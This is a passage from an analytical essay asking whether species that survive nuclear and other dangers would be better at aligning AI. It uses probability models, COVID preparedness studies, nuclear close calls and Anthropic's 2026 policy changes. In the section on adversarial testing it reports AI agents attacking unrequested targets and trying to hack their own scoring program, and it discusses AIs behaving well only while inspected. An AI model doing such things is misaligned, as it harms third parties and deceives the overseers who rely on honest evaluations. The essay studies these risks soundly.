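A simple example shows how much testing before launch could help. Suppose 60 percent of the AI designs a species comes up with are aligned. Its tests never fail a good design, and they catch four out of five bad ones. If the species launches its first design without testing it, it has a 60 percent chance of success. If it discards every design that fails and starts again, the chance that the one it eventually launches is aligned is

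0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) ≈ 88%

The test results have to reach whoever makes the decision. If half of the failures go unreported because engineers fear for their jobs or managers don't want to hear about them, the tests effectively catch only two out of five bad designs, and the chance of success falls to 71 percent. In this example, honest reporting raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points without any improvement in the tests. Amodei has acknowledged a version of this problem at his own company, Anthropic. Its published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, as he writes in a line that Ball quotes, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." In his essay, Amodei argues for outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

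Many dangerous technologies would give a species practice at reporting problems openly. A reactor operator who hides a fault, or a laboratory that conceals an escaped germ, can turn a small problem into a disaster. Species that punished those who reported such problems would presumably have had more disasters, so fewer of them would have survived.

The example assumes that each new design has a fresh chance of being good. If all of a species' designs share a flaw that the tests usually but not always catch, starting again doesn't help, because a bad design will eventually pass by chance and the species will launch it. After a long run of failures, a careful species would have to suspect a shared flaw and either change its methods or stop trying.

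Racing can defeat this kind of care even when everyone involved understands the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a disaster that would strike both competitors, whichever of them caused it. If a country expects its rival to go ahead anyway, it can't escape the disaster by holding back, so the disaster gives it no reason to wait, and the fear of coming second decides the matter. A country's willingness to wait therefore depends on agreements that its rival will keep.

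A deeper objection is that a species can stay at peace for a thousand years simply because its members don't attack each other, whereas alignment requires them to design an AI that keeps their values. A species could be very good at restraint and still lack the computer science to do that.

There are two answers to this. First, earlier dangers also demanded invention. Preventing accidental nuclear war, for instance, takes reliable warning systems and weapons that don't go off when dropped. Second, refraining is a large part of getting alignment right. In the example above, the species that tests its designs and the one that launches at once are equally good at designing AI, since 60 percent of each species' designs are good. The species that tests raises its chance of success from 60 to 88 percent entirely by refusing to launch the designs that fail.

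These answers work only if the species can produce a good design. A species that can't, and knows it, will be safe only as long as it goes without AI. Its care would prevent a bad successor without producing an aligned one.

### Practice with adversaries

An AI, unlike a reactor, might behave better because an inspector is present. Ball's account of Amodei's September 2026 essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring their performance. If an AI can interfere with its own evaluation, its testers need to consider how a good result could be false.

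People also learn this habit from arms control. Inspectors checking whether a rival has dismantled its weapons assume it may be hiding some, so they look for evidence that would be hard to fake. A species that has done this for centuries would have people who know how to test something that may be trying to fool them. The species might also be quicker to accept that a system can behave well for years and then stop.

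But a species that has been peaceful for a very long time may have forgotten all this, or never needed it. For example, a people who rarely lie and have not had an enemy in ten thousand years might test their AI by asking it what it wants, get a reassuring answer, and put it in charge.

One reply is that a peaceful species isn't necessarily a trusting one. If it kept the peace through the kind of policing Bostrom describes, its police would know a good deal about deception. Peaceful species may also have learned about deception from fraud, games or politics. Another reply is that testers can be careful without imagining a scheming machine, by asking what would happen if their tests were wrong and limiting what the AI could do in that case.

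Both replies are reasonable, but they apply better to some species than to others. Species that kept the peace through inspection should be well prepared. Those that are peaceful because they are gentle and trusting would have to rely on general caution, and might not know what to look for. The kindest species may therefore not build the most faithful machines.

### Soares's guess about other species

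Few people have estimated how often other species would succeed at alignment. In his 2022 essay, Soares guessed that one third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He used this guess to estimate what would happen if humans never built superintelligence. He gave a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humanity, a 30 percent chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20 percent chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe.

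He admitted, "I don't have much of an argument for this." He had a general sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard," and he supposed that a fair number of species would be smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans at the same level of technology. He also noted that species have a strong interest in solving the problem and could be better equipped for it in several ways. For example, a hive mind would probably find alignment easier because it would not need to rush.

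Soares was pessimistic about humanity's chances. He says in a footnote that he would have been inclined to put the alien failure rate even lower if the only evolved species we have observed did not seem "dead-set on destroying itself." His estimate is therefore based on an impression of how hard the problem is and on one discouraging example.

This is very weak evidence about the true failure rate. It is more useful for showing how an alignment researcher thinks the problem works. If humans are likely to fail at something that most species manage, then species must differ a great deal in their ability to do it, and the carry-over claim requires such differences. If half of all species were careful and care doubled the chance of success, his overall figure would mean that careful species succeed 89 percent of the time and careless ones 44 percent. But the overall figure would be the same if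 both groups succeeded two thirds of the time.

Soares does not list care among the advantages a species might have. The closest advantage on the list is coordination, which surviving dangerous technology plausibly selects for. It is less clear that survival selects for intelligence, since smarter species may also invent better weapons.

The hive mind is an odd case for the carry-over claim. It has no rivals to race, so it may never have learned restraint, and its long survival would not show that it had. If it persuaded itself that a flawed design was safe, there would also be no independent group to object.

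### A common cause of survival and success

Survival could also be a sign of success with AI if both have the same cause. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to its essay series *Better Futures* contains a small model with this structure. Forethought studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go well for humanity, so applying the model to aliens is an extension.

In the model, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2 percent if it is well run and 38 percent if it is badly run. "Flourishing" is how good the future is expected to be if the world survives, as a percentage of the best feasible future. It is 19 percent in the well-run world and 1 percent in the badly run one, so the average is 10 percent before accounting for their different chances of survival.

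Learning that a world has survived makes it more likely that it was well run:

P(well run | survived) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.62) ≈ 61%

Expected flourishing among survivors is then

0.61 × 19% + 0.39 × 1% ≈ 12%

So conditioning on survival raises expected flourishing from 10 percent to about 12. The gain is small because most badly run worlds survive too. There is a general formula for it. If S is a world's chance of survival and F is its flourishing, then

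(expected F among survivors) − (expected F overall) = Cov(S, F) / (average S)

The covariance, Cov(S, F), is positive when worlds with a high chance of survival also tend to have high flourishing. Here it is 0.0162, and dividing by the average survival chance of 0.80 gives survivors a gain of 2 percentage points over the average. The gain would be zero if survival and flourishing were unrelated, and negative if safer worlds tended to flourish less.

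To apply this to aliens, we can replace flourishing with a species' chance of building aligned AI. We also have to change what survival means. In a footnote, Forethought's *Supplement* counts a typical AI takeover as a failure to survive, but the carry-over claim is about species that survive other technologies and then build AI. The formula still holds, and it implies that survivors are better than average at alignment only if whatever helped them survive also helps with alignment. Good institutions might help with both, but a planet with little uranium would only help a species survive.

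Forethought uses its model to make almost the opposite point. Suppose someone steps in and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The world they saved was probably in trouble because it was badly run:

P(badly run | needed rescuing) = 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%

Its expected flourishing is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, instead of 10%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth only about a fifth of what someone who ignored this would think.

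The supplement's bibliography includes an earlier version of the idea, *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), by Phil Trammell. Trammell imagined that human psychology might turn out to be either peaceful, so that violence eventually disappears, or permanently prone to rage. Preventing an asteroid impact saves both kinds of world equally, because the chance of an impact doesn't depend on psychology. Preventing nuclear war mostly saves the violent kind. If violent worlds have terrible futures, the risk of war acts as a "fuse" that ends them before they can do more harm. Trammell argued that the value of saving a world from a danger depends on what kind of world is likely to face that danger, but he did not conclude that people should stop trying to prevent wars.

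Sagan's argument, in these terms, is that the fuse has already eliminated the violent species. The 1.9 percent result shows when that argument would fail. Alien species presumably have no outside rescuers, but luck can save them in the same way. For example, a warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, and war might be avoided only because one officer doubts the report. If this kind of luck is equally common in well-run and badly run species, then a narrow escape is evidence of bad management, and a species that has had many narrow escapes is a poor candidate for building aligned AI.

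Survival is better evidence of care on a harsh planet than on a gentle one, but narrow escapes weaken that evidence. The best candidate for a careful species would be one that lived for a thousand years with bombs that were easy to make and never came close to using them. An astronomer who detected its signals could not distinguish it from a species that had been lucky a dozen times. However, Forethought notes that lucky worlds should be less common among those that last, since a prevented catastrophe suggests that the yearly risk is high and that another may follow.

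One cause can also push survival and success in opposite directions. Forethought gives an example that counts against its own argument. It may be possible to get far more intelligence out of each unit of computing than anyone now manages. If so, AI would become dangerous sooner, but a good future could also achieve more with the same hardware. Worlds that needed rescuing from AI would be more likely to be of this kind, and saving them would be worth more. Forethought considers this point weaker than the one about badly run worlds, but accepts that this is debatable.

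Inventiveness could work in a similar way among aliens. An inventive species might be better at alignment but also discover more ways to destroy itself. Selection for survival would then remove some of the species most able to solve alignment, which could cancel part of the advantage from good institutions.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a reply to *Better Futures*, gives reasons to doubt that survivors would be well run if survival is rare. It considers cases where humanity survives even though AI was likely to destroy it. Governments in these cases might have behaved with unexpected good sense, but they might equally have been foolish enough to start a nuclear war over something trivial, which accidentally halted AI development. Humanity might also have survived because terrorists attacked data centres, or because a collapse destroyed most human knowledge.

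Such events could leave a species alive without making it any better at alignment, and it might later rebuild and try again. The reply also describes a case of pure luck, in which the outcome depends entirely on the random numbers that developers use to start training an AI, and only 1 percent of the possible starting points turn out well. The surviving worlds would then be ordinary in every other respect, including how careful their inhabitants were.

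## Does competence carry over from one danger to another?

We have no alien species to compare with humanity, so we can't directly test whether the traits that keep a species alive also help it with alignment. But we can compare about two hundred countries, which often face the same danger at the same time. If competence is a general trait, countries that are well organized for one danger should tend to cope well with the next.

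The COVID-19 pandemic came close to being a test of this, because researchers had graded nearly every country's readiness only months before it began.

### The countries that were ready

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 but later lost more than a million people to COVID-19. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had no more deaths than usual in the first two years of the pandemic.

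Early studies made the index look useless or even misleading. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million up to July 2020 with the index and with scores from outside reviews of countries' health defences. The researchers had expected better-prepared countries to have fewer deaths, but higher scores were weakly correlated with more deaths (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the reviews). The two sets of scores agreed closely (0.82), so a quirk in one of them can't explain the result.

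The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also changed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major countries of the European Union plus the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head.

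Raw COVID-19 death counts make badly prepared countries look better than they are. The disease mostly killed old people, and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations. Countries that test few people also record few of their COVID-19 deaths.

Suppose there are two countries. In the first, 10 percent of people catch the virus and 1 percent of those infected die, because the population is old. That makes 1,000 deaths per million people, and the country records them all. In the second, 20 percent catch it but only 0.25 percent of those infected die, because the population is young. That makes 500 deaths per million, but the country records only 250 of them. The first country therefore records four times as many deaths per million, even though it kept infections to half the second country's level. If the two populations had been the same age, the first would have had half as many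 deaths per million as the second.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems. It compared countries' death rates 300 days after their first reported case, holding income constant, and estimated the ratio by which the rate changed with each extra 10 percent on the index. A ratio below 1 means that higher scores went with lower death rates.

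| Death rate | Ratio for each extra 10 percent | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

So the apparent harm from preparedness becomes a modest benefit, about 10 percent fewer deaths, although the uncertainty range extends to no effect. The benefit was larger at 100 days, when the ratio was 0.84. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) used different statistical methods and measured total excess deaths. They also concluded that the puzzle came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and the virus's earlier arrival in well-prepared countries.

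Scores on the index run from about 16 to 83.5. If each ten points means 10 percent fewer deaths, the best-prepared country should have about half the death rate of the worst-prepared one, assuming equal incomes. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but it requires a difference as large as the index's whole range.

A larger study found even less evidence that preparedness helped. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022) covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, population density and income, and death rates among infected people for factors such as age, obesity, smoking and air pollution. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either outcome.

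Trust was a better predictor. Countries whose people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, and so did countries with less corruption. If the association is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40 percent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent. Causation is far from certain, though, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways that no study can fully adjust for.

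The two larger studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the benefit of preparedness was already shrinking between day 100 and day 300, and the *Lancet* study followed countries for much longer. Neither study explains most of what happened. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the large differences between countries as incompletely explained.

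The preparedness results are discouraging for the carry-over claim. The index measured readiness for epidemics, but even when the danger was an epidemic, the benefit was small and uncertain. The carry-over claim requires competence at managing bombs to extend to software, which is a much less similar danger.

The results on trust are more encouraging. Countries did not build up trust in order to fight a virus, yet this general feature of a society seems to have helped them do so. The finding also fits the idea of institutional competence, which includes the ability to sustain a response. People are more likely to stay at home when they think the government is telling them the truth and their neighbours are staying at home too.

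But trust may help with some dangers and not others. Controlling a pandemic takes the cooperation of millions of people, while building AI carefully depends mostly on a few companies and the governments that oversee them. People who trust easily could also be too quick to believe a developer who reports that everything is fine. A society can handle one danger well and another badly. The United States did badly in the pandemic despite topping the index, but it has kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without setting one off by accident.

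### Did care or luck prevent nuclear war?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. How much credit humanity deserves for this depends partly on a few incidents that might have ended in nuclear use.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and was extremely hot inside. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain decided that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was travelling on B-59 and helped calm him. Other Soviet officers have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

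On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

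Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, later said in the documentary *The Fog of War*, "It was luck that prevented nuclear war." The most detailed support for this view comes from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan. He went through the records of the American nuclear forces and found many more near accidents than the public knew about. Some of them began with the safeguards themselves. In October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

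Kenneth Waltz, who debated Scott Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), thought that nuclear weapons make even reckless leaders careful, because any leader can see that a nuclear war might destroy the country. Bruno Tertrais, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), re-examined the best-known close calls and credited prudence and working safeguards instead of luck. Petrov, for example, could not launch anything himself. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have noticed that the radar screens were empty.

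Survival provides some evidence. Suppose the world has been through ten such scares since 1945. If each had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, humanity had a 35 percent chance of getting through all ten. If each had a 1 percent chance, humanity had a 90 percent chance. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the safer one a probability of 72 percent. This reasoning is legitimate if Thomas is right that people can learn from their own survival. It slightly favours Tertrais, but it does not explain why there were ten scares.

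Humans also learned from some of their scares. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed that year to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States fitted many of its weapons with coded locks. A species that survives by luck and then fixes what nearly killed it is in a better position than we would conclude from its narrow escapes alone.

How much of this would help with AI depends on what kept the peace. If it was luck, nothing carries over. If it was largely fear of retaliation, as Waltz argues, little carries over, because that fear works poorly against a misaligned AI. Only the explanation Tertrais favours gives the carry-over claim much support, because AI developers could also check alarms, doubt new equipment and build in several chances to stop. The evidence seems to support a mixture of all three, in unknown proportions.

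Confidence about AI can rest on the same uncertain record. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January essay, mockingly describes his strategy as relying on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute. The complaint has some force, because a run of last-minute escapes would look the same whether it came from skill or luck.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

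Anthropic is a useful test of how humans are handling AI, because its leaders have long warned that the technology could be catastrophic. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a detailed policy on catastrophic risks from its models. It committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place in time.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the decision to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

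The new policy retains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave similarly, holding back when they expect others to.

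Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, gave a different kind of reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

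Strict rules can undermine caution, because testers have a reason not to report a failure when the consequences are ruinous. A species with centuries of experience might know how to keep its rules strict and its testing honest, for instance by having outsiders do the testing. Anthropic instead relaxed such a rule and chose to publish regular reports on its models' risks, which outsiders review only in certain cases.

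Karnofsky also describes a grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in the grey zone might seem to be raising a false alarm, and he thinks some of its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

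The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* criticized the change as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their safety commitments "as profit incentives grow." Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They added that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem the company complains about.

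Even so, Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive, because they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old promise had always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it whenever a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

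That defence is reasonable, but if the promise was never likely to hold, the most safety-minded company in the field had no working commitment to stop even before it withdrew the promise. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft of the new policy. He told *TIME*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that it showed Anthropic thinks it must go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk are falling behind the models.

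The company and its critics also give different diagnoses. Humanity is short of institutional competence if competition forced Anthropic to act as it did, and short of care if the motive was profit. In November 2026, just before the company sold shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* took the harsher view. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. Both diagnoses can be true, and outsiders have little way to tell how much each explains.

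### Six weeks, or two to three days

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building AI were asking for help to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

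Then, in November, he announced the delay of at least six weeks, which moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Waiting without first having an accident is a clear example of care, and the nuclear powers showed less care than this before 1962.

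The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used their model to estimate a median effect of two to three days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company stops only the pretraining run. Its research continues, so it still makes much of the progress it would have made in those weeks.

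A less conspicuous measure could matter more. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, fully automated AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

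These figures are small compared with the speed of the field. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. But the figures measure only when dangerous abilities appear. Anthropic wanted the time for work on alignment and security, which could succeed without changing that date, and the modelling can't show whether it will.

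Some people doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter separately noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to safety work, which would be a strange thing to do for show.

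Lifland would go much further. He and his colleagues want the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

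### Is humanity behaving like a careful survivor?

Amodei's reason has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which was driven by fear of a German bomb. So humans seem to have carried the habit of racing from nuclear weapons to AI, along with whatever care they learned.

They have also carried over some of the remedies. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is probably the clearest recent example of carry-over, since the hotline of 1963 was developed for the nuclear danger. The steps towards an AI hotline came less than four years after ChatGPT introduced the public to modern AI, whereas the first hotline came eighteen years after the first bomb, and after a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control had failed.

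That may not be quick enough. The nuclear powers had time to make mistakes and negotiate afterwards, but AI companies' leads over their rivals are measured in months.

The events of 2026 suggest that people wanted to be more careful than their institutions allowed. Over a thousand employees at AI companies asked for a way to slow down together because they did not have one. Anthropic said it would hold back if it were far enough ahead or if its rivals were equally safe, but neither condition held. This resembles the situation of the cautious towns of the Velm. It is some evidence against the carry-over claim, because we might have expected eighty years of living with nuclear weapons to leave humanity with institutions that could do better.

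This is only weak evidence, though, because the claim implies little about humanity. At the hazard rates used earlier, eighty years of survival raises the probability that a species is careful from 50 to 59 percent, so a mixed performance is about what we should expect. A species that had kept its weapons under control for a thousand years and then raced to build AI would be much stronger evidence.

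### Many countries, one species

Countries and companies are poor substitutes for species. People in all countries share the same biology, and most countries share much of their science. Countries also help one another. Many of those that vaccinated their people against COVID-19 had no part in inventing the vaccines, whereas a species that fails to align its AI can't get the solution from another species.

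If species differ in competence more than countries do, competence could matter more among species than the pandemic studies suggest. Let v be how much results vary because of competence, and n how much they vary for all other reasons. If the two are independent, the correlation between competence and results is

r = v / √(v² + n²)

Suppose r is 0.3 among countries, which fits v = 0.3 and n = 0.95. If competence varies three times as much among species, v rises to 0.9 and the correlation to 0.69. But planets probably also differ more than countries do, which raises n. If n triples as well, the correlation stays at 0.3. So the modest results from the pandemic don't show whether competence matters more than modestly among species.

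A company's conduct is also a misleading guide to the character of the species that runs it, because it partly reflects the market the company works in. Disasters may eliminate reckless species over centuries, but competition may eliminate careful companies within months, since a company that waits can lose its customers, its investors and its influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei hopes competition will instead favor careful companies, in a "Race to the Top" where they attract the best staff and their rivals copy them. He tells new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies often become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic's version of the top is still woefully inadequate, and that a company trying to lead the race also speeds it up.

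Even learning how AI turns out on Earth would hardly test the carry-over claim. In the earlier example, a species that reached AI after eighty dangerous years had a 32 percent chance of an aligned successor if care helped, and 30 percent if survival had not selected for it. A success on Earth would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about 1.07, and a failure by about 0.97.

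## Can the difficulty of alignment outweigh a species' character?

In the examples so far, careful species aligned their AI 40 percent of the time and reckless ones 20 percent. These invented figures rest on the assumption that alignment is hard enough for many species to fail, but not so hard that care is useless. According to the swamping objection, alignment is instead either so hard that nearly every species fails or so easy that nearly every species succeeds, so being careful makes little difference.

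A simple model shows when the objection works:

P(aligned) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

Here c is how careful a species is, d is how difficult alignment is, and k is how strongly care affects the result. A species whose care equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of building an aligned successor. Equivalently, a species succeeds if its care plus its luck exceeds the difficulty. When k is high, luck is usually small, so the outcome depends more on care.

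Let k be 2, and let careful species have c = 1 and reckless ones c = −1. The last column assumes that equal numbers of careful and reckless species build AI.

| Difficulty (d) | Careful species that succeed | Reckless species that succeed | Careful share of aligned successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 50% |
| −2 | 99.8% | 88% | 53% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 98% |
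| 5 | 0.03% | 0.0006% | 98% |

Care raises the probability of alignment by 76 percentage points when the difficulty d is 0, by 12 points when d is 2 or −2, and by almost nothing when d is 5 or −5. The earlier figures of 40 and 20 percent fit a d of about 1.8 and a k of about 0.5, which means a fairly hard problem in which care helps much less than it does here.

### Rare successes

At d = 5, a careful species has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of building an aligned successor, and a reckless one has about a 1 in 160,000 chance. No sensible species would build AI at either of these odds. But if a million species of each kind did, about 335 careful ones and 6 reckless ones would succeed, a ratio of about 55 to 1.

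Whether careful species are likely to build aligned AI is a different question from whether species that built aligned AI are likely to have been careful. Almost nobody who trains for the Olympics wins a medal, even though almost every medallist has trained for years. A species deciding whether to build AI needs the answer to the first question. The second matters to someone who already knows that a successor is aligned and wonders what its makers were like.

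The pattern reverses when alignment is easy. At d = −5, cautious and reckless species both nearly always succeed, so an aligned successor is almost no evidence of which kind built it. The rare misaligned successors come from reckless species about 55 times as often as from cautious ones.

Despite the 55 to 1 ratio, an ancient machine civilization is unlikely to be aligned with its makers at d = 5. Even if careful species had built every such civilization in the Galaxy, only about one in 3,000 would be aligned.

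The ratio also depends on the numbers chosen. If only one builder in a hundred is careful, careful builders produce 36 percent of the aligned successors. If k is 0.5 instead of 2, with equal numbers of each kind of builder, the ratio at d = 5 falls to about 2.5 to 1.

### When luck decides

The model also assumes that huge strokes of luck are extremely rare. Suppose one species in a hundred gets an aligned successor by accident, whatever it does. At d = 5, about 1.03 percent of careful species and 1.00 percent of reckless ones then succeed, so the ratio falls from 55 to nearly 1. Even if such accidents happen to only one species in 10,000, the ratio is about 4. Accidental success can therefore be rare and still hide the effect of care, as long as it is more common than earned success.

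In the extreme case described earlier, the outcome depends entirely on the random numbers that start a single training run. If 1 percent of the starting points turn out well and nobody can tell which, careful and reckless species both succeed 1 percent of the time, so careful species are no more common among the successes than among all the species that tried.

But a careful species might not settle for one run. It could train a new AI from different random numbers whenever a test went badly. If its tests never fail a good AI and catch four out of five bad ones, as in the earlier testing example, the chance that the AI it finally launches is aligned is

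0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

If the tests caught 999 of every 1,000 bad AIs, the chance that an AI that passed was good would be 91 percent, though the species would have to train about 90 AIs on average before one passed. So care improves a species' odds unless it gets only one attempt or cannot tell a good AI from a bad one.

### How hard do people think alignment is?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known defenders of the view that alignment is very hard. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is limited to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques," as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky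 and Soares, likewise expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, but they say a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

In the model's terms, they think d is very high now but need not stay high. So Soares could guess in 2022 that only a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and still expect humans to fail if they carry on as they are.

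In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares explained why alignment is difficult. Like Amodei, he thinks developers grow an AI rather than build it, so they cannot find and delete the line of code responsible for a bad drive. He compared growing an AI to human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat reasonably healthy food because that was what was available. Once people could make whatever they liked, the same taste led them to make Oreos. A small difference between what an AI pursues and what its makers wanted could likewise become a large one when the AI has more options.

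Yudkowsky has also blamed human character. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard." Failing to solve the problem and not trying hard are separate complaints. If humans fail because they hardly try, their failure is weak evidence about how a species that tried harder would do.

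At the other extreme, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is Easy to Control*, that developers can read and change every number in an AI and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with another person. If these advantages make alignment easy, d is very low and even careless species will usually succeed.

Rohan Subramani, writing as RohanS (2026), gives a more recent and more worried version in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*. He is about 90 percent confident that today's AIs do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that's right, he thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that it will remain true of early superintelligences, for a combined probability of 72 percent. But he thinks that even then AI would pose an existential risk of more than 10 percent, because of what it might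 do on the few remaining inputs.

That worry is reasonable, because a successor would make many decisions. If it made a trillion a year and got one in a billion wrong, it would make a thousand mistakes a year. Whether this matters depends on how bad the mistakes are and whether anything can correct them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Subramani, thought most of the danger comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about today's AIs would also be true of human slaves, who might nearly always obey without sharing their owners' aims.

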